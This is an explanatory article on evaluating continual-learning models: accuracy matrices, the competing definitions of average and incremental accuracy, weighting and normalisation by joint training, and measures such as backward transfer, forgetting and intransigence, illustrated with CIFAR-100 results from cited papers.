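# Evaluating continual learning by accuracy on all seen tasks, averaged over task orders and seeds

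## What does it mean to test a model that learns tasks one after another?

Continual learning is the study of how one machine learning model can learn from data that arrives in pieces over time, instead of from a single dataset. Researchers usually call each piece a task. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, give the example of a hospital that develops a diagnostic system on its own patients and hands it to a second hospital, which refines it on a different group. The first hospital's records may not leave the building, so the second hospital cannot repeat the original training. Doctors would still want the system to work for both groups, so after each round of training, somebody has to test it on every group it has been trained on so far.

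Most experiments use simple datasets such as CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, among them trout, tulips, buses and castles. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). To make a continual-learning problem, a researcher splits the 100 classes into ten tasks of ten classes each, so every task has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The model trains on the first task, loses access to those images, trains on the second, and so on to the tenth.

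### Why later training overwrites earlier skills

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an answer. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the current examples. While the network trains on task 2, no examples from task 1 appear, so training doesn't penalize changes that ruin its performance on task 1. Because both tasks use the same weights, the weights drift away from the values that suited task 1.

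*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts that Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small changes made while learning a new task would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 found instead that even a little training on new data caused drastic losses of earlier learning, and the name "catastrophic forgetting" dates from that work. The same network learns both tasks if it sees their examples mixed together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

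Ordinary training mixes old and new material throughout. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (Mai, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the conventional procedure as making many passes over one static dataset, drawing each small batch at random.

Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-incremental learning*, measured what happens without the mixing, using CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Their network classified 80.7% of test images correctly after the first task. Its average accuracy on all the tasks seen so far fell to 27.9% after three tasks and 7.9% after ten. A network would score about 8% if it got four in five images right for the newest ten classes and none right for the other ninety. Their breakdown of the errors shows that the network did overwhelmingly assign images from old classes to the newest ones.

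No single one of these numbers is the network's accuracy. A conventional test assumes that training ends once and that the test images have the same mix of classes as the training images. Here training has ten stopping points, and someone might start using the model at any of them. The test also grows at each one, from 1,000 images in ten classes to 10,000 images in a hundred. Evaluators therefore test after every task and record the results in an accuracy matrix, whose entry R[i,j] is the accuracy on the j-th presented task after training on the i-th.

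### The same photographs, three different tests

The same network can score very differently on the same photographs depending on what information the evaluator supplies with each one. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) classifies tests by whether the model is told which task each input comes from and, if not, whether it has to infer the task.

A model might be tested on a photograph of a trout, a class in task 4. In task-incremental learning, the evaluator tells the model that the photograph belongs to task 4, and the model picks from that task's ten classes. In class-incremental learning, the model gets only the photograph and picks from all classes seen so far, which total a hundred after the last task. Random guessing would then score 1%, compared with 10% when the task is known.

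Domain-incremental learning does not suit this dataset well. The model again gets only the photograph, but it answers with the class's position within its task, from one to ten, so "third" is correct for the trout and for the third class of every other task. The setting makes more sense when the labels keep their meaning and the inputs change, for instance when a system learns to recognise objects indoors and later must recognise the same objects outdoors.

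Accuracy depends heavily on whether the model is told which task each test example comes from. With a version of plain training that leaves the output weights of old classes unchanged, Masana and colleagues got 38.3% after ten tasks when the model was told the task and 10.1% when it was not. Learning without forgetting, which penalises changes in the network's outputs, got 76.6% and 30.2%. Part of the difficulty in the second setting, called class-incremental, is that the network never sees classes from different tasks together. It may learn to separate cats from dogs and later cows from horses without ever being trained to separate cats from cows.

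Researchers disagree about whether the easiest of these tests, which tells the model which task it faces at test time, is worth running. Farquhar and Gal object to giving the model this information. They argue that a Mars rover that could reliably tell rock from dust could keep a separate driving policy for each and might not need continual learning. Van de Ven and colleagues accept that separate models would remove forgetting, but conclude only that the bar for this setting is too low. Someone learning the violin after the piano always knows which instrument they are playing, and the interesting question is whether the piano helps. On that view, a task-incremental method should have to beat a set of small separate networks, one per task, with the same total number of weights as the method.

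### Two goals and two reference models

A continual learner has to keep old skills (stability) and acquire new ones (plasticity). Improving one often worsens the other, because changing the weights freely helps the model learn new skills, while holding them still helps it keep old ones.

Masana and colleagues also tested something close to the extreme of stability by freezing every layer but the last after the first task, then training only the output weights of the new classes. After ten tasks this network scored 14.4%, better than plain training but still very poor, because features fitted to the first ten classes worked badly for the other ninety. Plasticity can also decline without being deliberately restricted. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) distinguishes forgetting from "loss of plasticity", in which changes accumulated during earlier learning make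 the model progressively less able to adapt. Research has concentrated on forgetting, and *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) describes plasticity as often an afterthought.

An accuracy of, say, 38% is hard to interpret without a comparison, and two reference models have become standard. Sequential fine-tuning trains on each task in turn with no protection against forgetting. Joint training uses the data of all tasks together, which the continual learner is not allowed to do, and shows roughly what accuracy the network could reach. In the experiment where fine-tuning ended at 7.9%, joint training reached 66.3%. Papers implement joint training slightly differently. Masana and colleagues retrained on all data so far at every step, which gives a reference value for each stage of the sequence, while van de Ven and colleagues trained once on everything.

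Most methods that try to close the gap belong to one of a few families, and many combine several.

- Replay stores some examples from earlier tasks, or generates imitations of them, and mixes them into later training.
- Weight-protecting penalties estimate how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and add a cost for moving the important ones.
- Separate parameters reserve a part of the network, or a whole small network, for each task.

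van de Ven and colleagues ran members of all three families on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, under each setting. The table gives the final accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The penalty method is elastic weight consolidation, and the replay method stored 100 images per class, a fifth of the training data.

| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
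| Weight penalty | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Replay | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Separate networks | 76.8 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The penalty looks as good as replay in the first column, but in the last column it is barely distinguishable from no protection. Van de Ven and colleagues propose that a penalty preserves what the network learned about each task but offers no way to compare classes across tasks, whereas replay shows the network classes from different tasks together. In the first column, neither method quite matches the separate networks, which is the comparison they recommend there.

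Joint training is a reference, not a strict upper limit. In the task-incremental setting, another replay method, which generates its own internal representations of old data, scored 79.1%, very slightly above joint training, though the difference is within the noise. Scores from different papers are also not directly comparable. When the model was told the task, fine-tuning scored 61.4% in van de Ven and colleagues' experiments, against 38.3% in Masana and colleagues', on the same dataset with the same division into ten tasks. One likely reason is that van de Ven and colleagues used frozen image-processing layers already trained on a related dataset, while Masana and colleagues trained from scratch.

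### What a seed fixes, and three things called "order"

Training is partly random. A program draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the examples before each pass and, in many networks, switches off random units during training. These random choices come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Two runs with the same seed, software and hardware should match, but they may not match exactly. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, traces small differences between same-seed runs to the way several processors add up numbers in parallel.

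What a seed controls depends on the code. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), on language models that take images as input, reports that its seed set the initial weights but not the data shuffling. All three runs therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the spread across runs reflects only part of the randomness.

In continual learning, the random seed often also determines which classes go into which task. van de Ven and colleagues divided the classes differently for each seed. Under another convention, which Masana and colleagues trace to the code of the method iCaRL, the classes are shuffled once with the seed 1993 and everyone uses that order. *A Model or 603 Exemplars* (2022) follows this convention in its main comparison and then repeats the experiment with five other seeds. Readers therefore have to check whether "averaged over five seeds" means five runs on the same sequence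 of tasks or one run on each of five different sequences.

The word "order" hides a similar ambiguity, since papers use it for at least three separate choices:

1. The grouping decides which classes share a task. One researcher might put trout, shark and ray into a single task of similar animals, and another might scatter them over three. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) compares alphabetical, random and similarity-based groupings of CIFAR-100, and the method it tests forgets more when similar classes sit together.
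2. The task order, properly speaking, is the sequence in which finished tasks arrive. Ten fixed tasks allow more than 3.6 million sequences.
3. The example order is the sequence of individual images within a task, which ordinary shuffling determines.

Many papers shuffle the list of classes and split it into groups of ten, which changes the grouping and the task order at once. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Lie of the Average*, count about 10^92 possible results of that procedure for 100 classes in ten tasks. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, note that researchers rarely discuss the order of examples and leave it to the averaging over seeds. In their experiments, a small network learned to imitate another network that slowly changed. Cutting the same data stream into smaller pieces changed which parts of it the small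 network retained, even with the total amount of training held constant, and so did reordering the pieces.

The seed, the task order and the grouping of material into tasks should be varied separately because each affects the result differently. Changing the seed on a fixed sequence of tasks shows how much results vary from randomness in training. Changing the order shows how much they depend on the sequence, and regrouping the material changes the tasks themselves. *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022) separates the first two by training on one sequence twice, with different seeds, and then on a reshuffled sequence, so that the effect of reshuffling can be compared with the effect of changing only the seed.

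### The protocol in five steps

1. Choose the setting, divide the data into tasks, and set aside test images for each task that the model never trains on.
2. Draw several task orders and several seeds, write down what each seed controls, and give every method the same ones.
3. For one order and one seed, train on the first task and test on it, then train on the second and test on both, and continue to the last task. Testing must leave the model unchanged.
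4. After each training step, average the accuracy over all the tasks seen so far.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every order and seed, including runs of sequential fine-tuning and joint training, then average across the runs and report how widely they vary.

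## How is accuracy on all tasks seen so far calculated?

Each run of the protocol produces a table of test accuracies, and the usual summaries are averages over parts of it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) gave this table its standard form in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They objected that most papers reported only the average performance across all tasks, and proposed testing the model on all T tasks, including those it has not yet trained on, each time it finishes training on one. The results form a T × T accuracy matrix R, where R[i,j] is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i.

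Each row gives the model's accuracy on every task at one point in training, and each column tracks accuracy on one task through the sequence. The diagonal entries R[i,i] give the accuracy on each task just after the model learned it. Entries to the left of the diagonal are for earlier tasks, and entries to the right are for tasks the model has not yet learned. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use the entries on the right to measure whether earlier learning helps with later tasks. In a class-incremental test those entries are zero, because the model cannot predict a class it has not been trained on.

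The index j is a task's position in the sequence, so column 1 might hold the accuracy on fish in one run and on vehicles in the next. In a matrix averaged over several orders, column 1 therefore holds the average accuracy on whichever task came first. Papers also differ in which index they write first, sometimes within one paper. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) puts the training step first in its definition and the task first in its numerical example.

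### Four averages of the same six numbers

Seen-task accuracy after step t is the mean of the first t entries of row t:

A_t = (R[t,1] + R[t,2] + … + R[t,t]) / t

Chaudhry and colleagues call this the average accuracy and compute it at every step. They also note that, in the extreme case where every task contains a single class, naming the task at test time would give away the answer, so a model that had learned nothing would get a perfect score.

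Final accuracy, A_T, is the accuracy after the last task. *iCaRL* (2016), which proposed both a method and an evaluation procedure for class-incremental learning, recommends plotting the curve from A_1 to A_T. As a single-number summary, it uses the mean of these values, called average incremental accuracy.

Suppose a model learns three tasks and gets these accuracies, in percent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Seen-task accuracy |
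|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | | | A_1 = 95 |
| After task 2 | 80 | 92 | | A_2 = 86 |
| After task 3 | 70 | 84 | 90 | A_3 = 81.3 |

The final accuracy is 81.3%, and the average incremental accuracy is (95 + 86 + 81.3) / 3 = 87.4%. Confusing the two would cause an error of about six points.

The final value and the mean of the curve are easy to confuse because papers name them inconsistently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use "average accuracy" for the last row only, and so does *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025). Ke and Liu (2022), in *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks*, also use "average accuracy" for the final value, and call the mean of the curve "average incremental accuracy". "Overall average accuracy" is more ambiguous, since it means the seen-task accuracy after the latest task in *The Bayesian Approach to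 Continual Learning* (2025) and the mean of the whole curve in *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025).

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, define "accuracy" as the mean of all entries on and below the diagonal, each counted equally. They call the mean of the diagonal "in-domain accuracy" and say that earlier work, including Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, called it average accuracy, although Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's formula averages the last row. Szűcs, Jacsev and colleagues (2026), in *TypiCore*, call the diagonal mean "learning accuracy". The table gives the value under each definition for the example above.

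| Which entries | Value | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Last row | 81.3 | average accuracy (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato; Ke and Liu); overall average accuracy (*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*) |
| Mean of the row means | 87.4 | average incremental accuracy (*iCaRL*); overall average accuracy (*Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning*) |
| All six entries | 85.2 | accuracy (Lin and colleagues) |
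| Diagonal | 92.3 | learning accuracy (Szűcs and colleagues); in-domain accuracy (Lin and colleagues) |

A paper that prints its formula removes the doubt.

### Averaging over tasks or over test images

A_t gives every task the same weight. The alternative is to pool the test images of all seen tasks and compute the fraction the model classifies correctly. The two methods give the same result when the test sets are equal in size, as with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, but they can differ a great deal otherwise.

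Suppose a diagnostic system trains at one hospital and then at another, and the test sets hold 1,000 patients from the first and 100 from the second. The system correctly diagnoses 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. Averaging over tasks gives (90 + 50) / 2 = 70%. Pooling all the patients gives (900 + 50) / 1,100 = 86.4%.

The pooled figure estimates the share of patients who get a correct diagnosis, provided that the test sets reflect how many patients each hospital will send. The task average measures how well the system does at a typical hospital, and it is the better choice when each task matters in its own right or when the test set sizes are an accident of data collection. Here it also shows the failure at the second hospital, which pooling nearly hides. But the task average is noisier because half of it depends on 100 patients. Sampling error alone gives it a standard error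 of about 2.5 points, compared with 1.0 for the pooled figure.

Both conventions are in current use. *iCaRL* and *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) measure accuracy on the combined test set of all seen classes, which is pooling. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) weights each task by its number of classes, and Masana and colleagues use a similar weighting when tasks differ in size. Class weighting and pooling give the same result when every class has the same number of test images. Szűcs and colleagues average over tasks without weights, on recordings of human movement in which some classes are much more common than others. Within each of their tasks, the more common class still counts for more, so counting every class equally requires averaging over classes instead.

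*FedGTEA* (2025), in which several clients each learn from their own data, weights each result by the number of training examples behind it. The weighting is meant to account for differences in task difficulty, but a task with few examples may well be harder than one with many.

The choice between pooling all test images and averaging over tasks matters most when the first task is deliberately large. *DER* (2021) uses a version of CIFAR-100 in which the model first learns 50 classes together and then the other 50 in 2, 5 or 10 steps. The ten-step version adds five classes at a time. If a model finishes it with 80% accuracy on the first 50 classes and 40% on each later group, pooling gives 60%, because the first task supplies half of the test images. Averaging over the eleven tasks gives 43.6%. Both methods are valid, but results in a table are only comparable if they all use the same one.

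### The weights hidden in average incremental accuracy

The average incremental accuracy appears to treat all tasks alike, and it does not. Each row of the matrix contributes 1/T of the total, and the t entries in row t share that contribution equally, so each of them has weight 1/(T × t). The first task has an entry in every row, which adds up to

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T) / T

The last task has only one entry, in the last row, and that entry has weight 1/T². The table gives each position's weight, in percent, under three of the summaries for ten tasks.

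| Position in the sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average incremental accuracy | 29.3 | 19.3 | 14.3 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Mean of all entries | 18.2 | 16.4 | 14.5 | 12.7 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Final accuracy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first five of ten tasks account for 82% of the weight in average incremental accuracy. Scoring ten points higher on the last task raises the average incremental accuracy by 0.1 points, while scoring ten points higher on the first task throughout the sequence raises it by 2.9 points. Either improvement raises the final accuracy by one point. The imbalance grows with the length of the sequence. *iCaRL* also splits CIFAR-100 into 50 tasks of two classes, where the first task has 225 times the weight of the last.

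Giving early tasks more weight is partly reasonable. If people use a model throughout its training, they will on average ask it about early tasks more often, because those have been around longer. But the weighting favours methods that retain the first task at the expense of later ones, and it makes the score depend on which task came first.

Starting with 50 classes makes the skew even stronger. With pooled accuracy and ten further steps, the first task supplies all of the test images at the start and half of them at the end, for an average share of 70% over the eleven measurements. The share is still 67% if a paper leaves the starting point out of the average. The reported number therefore mostly measures accuracy on 50 classes that the model learned all at once, as in ordinary training.

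An experiment by Masana and colleagues shows that average incremental accuracy and final accuracy measure different things. They tested two versions of plain fine-tuning with a small store of old images to replay. One always kept 2,000 images, regardless of how many classes it had seen. The other kept 20 per class, so it reached 2,000 only after the tenth task. After three tasks the first version scored 61.7% and the second 46.0%, and after ten tasks they scored 37.9% and 34.6%. Final accuracy compares the two when their stores are the same size. Average incremental accuracy also includes earlier steps, when the first version had more stored images (over three times as many at the third step), which may or may not count as an advantage of the method.

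### Why the curve falls even with a perfect memory

In a class-incremental test, A_t usually falls from one step to the next even if the model forgets nothing, because each task adds classes to choose from. With ten classes per task, the accuracy of random guessing drops from 10% after the first task to 5% after the second, 3.3% after the third and 1% after the tenth.

Real models lose accuracy for the same reason. If a network's score for each class on a given photograph never changes, a correct class that scores highest among a hundred candidates also scores highest among any ten that include it. But if the correct class is trout and it scores highest among ten candidates, one of ninety added later may still score higher. Adding candidates can therefore turn right answers into wrong ones but not wrong answers into right ones.

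In Masana and colleagues' experiment, joint training, which has nothing to forget, ended about 14 points below the network's score on the first ten classes. About that much of any method's decline would therefore have happened without continual learning. Fine-tuning fell by 73 points, so most of its loss has other causes, including confusion between classes from different tasks.

The curve does not have to fall when the set of answers stays the same. Lin and colleagues sorted photographs from 2004 to 2014 by date and used the same eleven classes in every period. A method called Learning without Forgetting, trained on one period after another, averaged 77.8% accuracy on each period just after learning it and 79.6% on earlier periods when tested again later.

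### Dividing by joint training

Since joint training faces the same growing set of classes, dividing by its accuracy at each step removes much of the decline that the growth causes. *Memory Efficient Experience Replay for Streaming Learning* (2018) applies this idea, which it credits to Kemker and colleagues, to models that learn from a stream of examples. Write J_t for the accuracy of a model trained jointly on the first t tasks. The score is the mean of the ratios:

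Ω = (A_1/J_1 + A_2/J_2 + … + A_T/J_T) / T

A learner that matches joint training at every step scores 1, and its normalised curve is flat. If joint training in the three-task example had reached 95%, 93% and 91%, the ratios would be 1, 0.92 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.94. Four of the nearly fourteen points that the learner lost would then be due to the test getting harder.

The ratio can exceed 1. *Continual Learning with Deep Streaming Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2023) describes such cases as rare in practice, but *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that a method by Momeni and colleagues matched joint training on both text and image classification. A score near or above 1 may also mean that the joint model was poorly trained. The joint model needs the same care with training time and settings as the method under test, because a weak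 one inflates every method's ratio.

Training these joint models also takes a lot of compute. Ten tasks require ten joint models, the first trained on one task's data, the second on two, and so on. Together they process as much data as five and a half full joint runs. Changing the task order changes which classes the first few tasks contain, so researchers have to retrain nearly all of these models for every order. Masana and colleagues reduce the compute by starting each joint model from the previous one. Researchers with enough compute for only one joint model can normalise just the final accuracy.

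The correction is incomplete, because the ratio ignores chance. With two classes in the first task, a model that guesses scores at least 0.5 at the first step, and its ratio then sinks as classes arrive. Subtracting a baseline before dividing would deal with this. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), which tests language models on tasks with unlike reward scales, uses a score of that form:

(method − reference) / (maximum − reference)

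A score of 0 means no better than the reference, and 1 means the highest possible reward. Replacing the reference with chance accuracy and the maximum with J_t would give the equivalent score for seen-task accuracy. That paper's two scores also show how much the choice of reference matters. One uses a published result for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without memory of earlier problems. The other uses a memoryless run of the same language model that the method uses, with the same seed, and only this one separates the benefit of the method from the strength of the underlying model.

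Some papers subtract the method's final accuracy from joint accuracy instead of dividing by joint accuracy. *ProDER* (2025), on predicting faults in electricity grids, reports this gap. A ten-point gap is a ninth of joint accuracy when joint training reaches 90%, but a quarter when it reaches 40%. The paper treats the gap partly as a measure of forgetting, but the gap also includes anything the model failed to learn in the first place.

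### What the curve, the final value and the average leave out

The final accuracy doesn't show how accuracy changed during training. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* gives this as the reason why class-incremental research adopted the average incremental accuracy, which takes every stage into account. But the average can hide differences in final accuracy. A model with seen-task accuracies of 88%, 87.5% and 87% has an average of 87.5%, almost the same as the earlier example's 87.4%, yet it finishes nearly six points higher. Its accuracy is also still almost level when the third task ends, which matters to anyone planning to continue training.

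Plotting the curve solves this problem but leaves two others. First, each point is already an average over tasks, so A_2 = 86% could come from 80% on the old task and 92% on the new one, or from the reverse. Other measures, such as backward transfer and forgetting, can distinguish these cases. Second, the curve has only one point per task, and accuracy can change a lot between points. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) studies the sudden drop in accuracy on old tasks just after a switch to new material. A model may recover before training on the new task ends, so a task that falls from 95% to 40% and climbs back to 80% enters the matrix as 80%. The paper therefore also tracks the lowest accuracy reached on each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had already suggested testing more than once per task, which adds rows to the matrix.

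Frequent testing is necessary when tasks have no clear boundaries. In *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train on streams in which old and new classes mix. They report the area under the curve of accuracy on the classes seen so far, along with the final accuracy. On a dataset of bird species, their method beats the strongest competitor by 12.6% on area under the curve and 24.6% on final accuracy. The two gains can differ this much because the area includes the early part of the stream, when the model has seen only a few classes.

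Other recent papers make different choices. Szűcs and colleagues treat final accuracy as their main result and also report learning accuracy. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* uses average incremental accuracy as its primary measure. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* reports both final and average incremental accuracy, which adds one column to a results table.

None of these numbers measures how wrong a wrong answer is. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) splits CIFAR-100 into five tasks of twenty classes and tracks each class through every pass over the training data. For most old classes, accuracy drops to zero soon after a new task begins and stays there, while several graded measures of the model's outputs keep changing. Measures based on the model's confidence in the right class are less useful because they are also close to zero by then.

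The easiest safeguard is to publish the matrix. For ten tasks, it has 55 entries on and below the diagonal. From these and the test set sizes, a reader can compute any of the four averages, pooled or not. For the unpooled averages, averaging the matrices of several runs first gives the same result as computing the summary for each run and then averaging. This isn't true of the joint-training ratio when J_t varies between runs, so readers also need the joint accuracies for each run to compute it.

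## Can the average tell forgetting apart from poor learning of new tasks?

No, a low average accuracy on seen tasks can mean that a model learned each task well and then forgot it, or that it never learned the tasks well. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that the average mixes performance on the current task, retention of past tasks and interference from the latest training. Misreading the average may lead someone to change the method in the wrong direction, because a model that forgets needs more protection for its old skills, while one that learns poorly often needs less.

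### Two learners, one final accuracy

Learner A is the model from the earlier three-task example. Learner B scores lower on each new task but keeps what it has learned. Their accuracy matrices, in percent, are:

| | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | A, task 3 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | B, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 95 | | | 82 | | |
| After task 2 | 80 | 92 | | 82 | 82 | |
| After task 3 | 70 | 84 | 90 | 82 | 82 | 80 |

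Both last rows add up to 244, so both learners have a final accuracy of 81.3%. But their learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal entries R[i,i], is 92.3% for A and 81.3% for B.

To measure what happened to each task afterwards, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined backward transfer, the mean change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end:

BWT = ((R[T,1] − R[1,1]) + … + (R[T,T−1] − R[T−1,T−1])) / (T − 1)

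The sum leaves out the last task because no training follows it. Learner A lost 25 points on task 1 and 8 on task 2, so its backward transfer is −16.5. Learner B's backward transfer is 0.

A short derivation connects these numbers. Each entry in the last row equals the accuracy just after learning plus the change since then:

R[T,j] = R[j,j] + (R[T,j] − R[j,j])

Averaging both sides over all T tasks gives the final accuracy on the left and the learning accuracy as the first term on the right. The changes add up to (T − 1) × BWT, since the last task's change is zero, and the average divides that sum by T. Therefore

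final accuracy = learning accuracy + ((T − 1)/T) × backward transfer

Final accuracy is 92.3 − (2/3 × 16.5) = 81.3 for A and 81.3 + 0 = 81.3 for B. It is the sum of learning accuracy and weighted backward transfer, so many pairs of the two give the same final accuracy.

Average incremental accuracy differs between these two learners, at 87.4% for A and 81.8% for B, but it is no more reliable for telling forgetting apart from poor learning of new tasks. A third learner with rows (95), (95, 77) and (95, 77, 72) has seen-task accuracies of 95%, 86% and 81.3%, the same curve as A. This learner forgets nothing but learns each new task worse than the last.

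Such near-ties occur in real experiments. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) reports results on 20 tasks made from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way for each task. A single network trained on the tasks in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, averaged 69.2% accuracy on each task just after learning it and 55.4% on all tasks at the end. A set of small separate networks, one per task, averaged 55.8% at both points, because training one network cannot disturb another.

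We can also use the identity to calculate numbers that a paper leaves out. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 tasks of rotated digits and varied the number of passes over each task. With one, two and five passes, its final accuracy fell from 53% to 49% to 43%, and its backward transfer went from −8 to −25 to −40 points. Solving for learning accuracy gives about 61%, 73% and 81%. The network learned the tasks much better with more passes, but someone looking only at its final accuracy might conclude that it learned them worse.

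### How the forgetting measure differs from backward transfer

Chaudhry and colleagues proposed the forgetting measure in 2018. It starts from the best accuracy the model ever had on a task before the final step, instead of the accuracy just after learning it:

f_j = max(R[1,j], …, R[T−1,j]) − R[T,j]

The forgetting measure F is the mean of f_j over the first T − 1 tasks. For A, the drops are 95 − 70 = 25 and 92 − 84 = 8, so F is 16.5. For B, F is 0. Neither learner improved on a task after first learning it, so here F is backward transfer with the sign reversed.

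Backward transfer and the forgetting measure differ when accuracy on a task rises after the model first learns it. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks runs 70%, 80%, 60%, 50%. Backward transfer shows a loss of 20 points, and the forgetting measure shows a loss of 30. The ten-point difference is a gain from the second task that the model later lost, which backward transfer doesn't count. If accuracy instead runs 70%, 80%, 85%, backward transfer shows a gain of 15 points, but the forgetting measure shows a gain of only 5 because the previous best was 80%. Backward transfer is therefore better for measuring the net effect of later training, and the forgetting measure is better for detecting losses from a peak.

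A negative forgetting value means the model finished above its earlier best. *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026), a paper on outlining structures in heart ultrasound images, keeps negative values and counts them as improvement. Setting them to zero would hide that improvement.

Papers also use the same names for different formulas. Lin and colleagues call the plain mean of the entries below the diagonal "backward transfer". Mai and colleagues average the change at every later step and replace a negative result with zero. Ke and Liu credit their "forgetting rate" to Chaudhry and colleagues but measure the drop from the accuracy just after learning instead of from the best accuracy. *Knowing when we do not know* (2021), on sensor data, measures the drop from the best accuracy but divides by T instead of T − 1. The table applies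 each formula to the two learners.

| Name and source | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato) | −16.5 | 0 |
| Backward transfer (Lin and colleagues) | 78 | 82 |
| Positive backward transfer (Mai and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Forgetting (Chaudhry and colleagues) | 16.5 | 0 |
| Forgetting rate (Ke and Liu) | 16.5 | 0 |
| Forget (*Knowing when we do not know*) | 11 | 0 |

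Mai and colleagues' version gives both learners the same score, since it rewards improvement and ignores loss. They report forgetting separately for that reason.

### Learning accuracy needs a reference

A learning accuracy of 81.3% might be poor, or it might be all that the network could achieve on hard tasks. Intransigence, which Chaudhry and colleagues introduced alongside the forgetting measure, addresses this. For the k-th task it is

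I_k = a*_k − R[k,k]

where a*_k is the accuracy on that task of a reference model trained on all the data so far. Suppose the reference scores 95%, 94% and 93% on the newest task at the three steps. Learner A's intransigence is then 0, 2 and 3 points, and B's is 13, 12 and 13. The averages are 1.7 and 12.7, so B has a real learning problem and A hardly any.

Chaudhry and colleagues report intransigence for the last task only. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) averages it over all tasks, so the result equals the mean reference accuracy minus the learning accuracy. If all methods are trained on the same tasks and compared with the same reference, this average ranks them exactly as learning accuracy does. The reference shows how large the shortfall is, but it requires training a joint model for every step.

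In Chaudhry and colleagues' own results, these measures separate two methods with the same average accuracy. They split MNIST into five tasks of two digits, with the model choosing among all digits seen so far. Elastic weight consolidation and the replay method iCaRL both finished at 55.8%. Forgetting was 8 points for elastic weight consolidation and 19 for iCaRL, but on the last pair of digits elastic weight consolidation fell 77 points short of the reference and iCaRL fell 46 short.

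The choice of reference is debatable. Chaudhry and colleagues describe theirs as a standard classifier with access to all the datasets at all times, although their formula trains it only on the data so far. *Knowing when we do not know* treats full access as a very strong assumption in an incremental setting and argues that the comparison should use only the tasks seen so far. Training a model on each task alone would take less compute, but in class-incremental learning that model has an easier job because it chooses among fewer classes.

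A method can have strongly negative intransigence and still perform poorly overall. On CIFAR-100, Chaudhry and colleagues gave plain fine-tuning 25 stored images per old class. It beat the reference by 30 points on the last task, but its final accuracy was only 12.9% and its forgetting was 64 points. This is likely because fine-tuning is biased towards the newest classes, as Masana and colleagues found. The same bias inflates learning accuracy.

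Learning accuracy can also hide trends, because it averages over the sequence. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) notes that networks trained from scratch usually learn the first few tasks less well than later ones. Over a longer sequence, a decline across equally hard tasks would suggest loss of plasticity, so the diagonal entries are worth plotting in order.

The other weakness of learning accuracy is that a pretrained model may already be able to do a task before training on it. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) therefore reports the adaptation gain, R[k,k] − R[k−1,k], next to learning accuracy. A model that scores 78% on a task before training on it and 80% after has a learning accuracy of 80% on that task but an adaptation gain of only 2 percentage points.

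### A model that learns nothing forgets nothing

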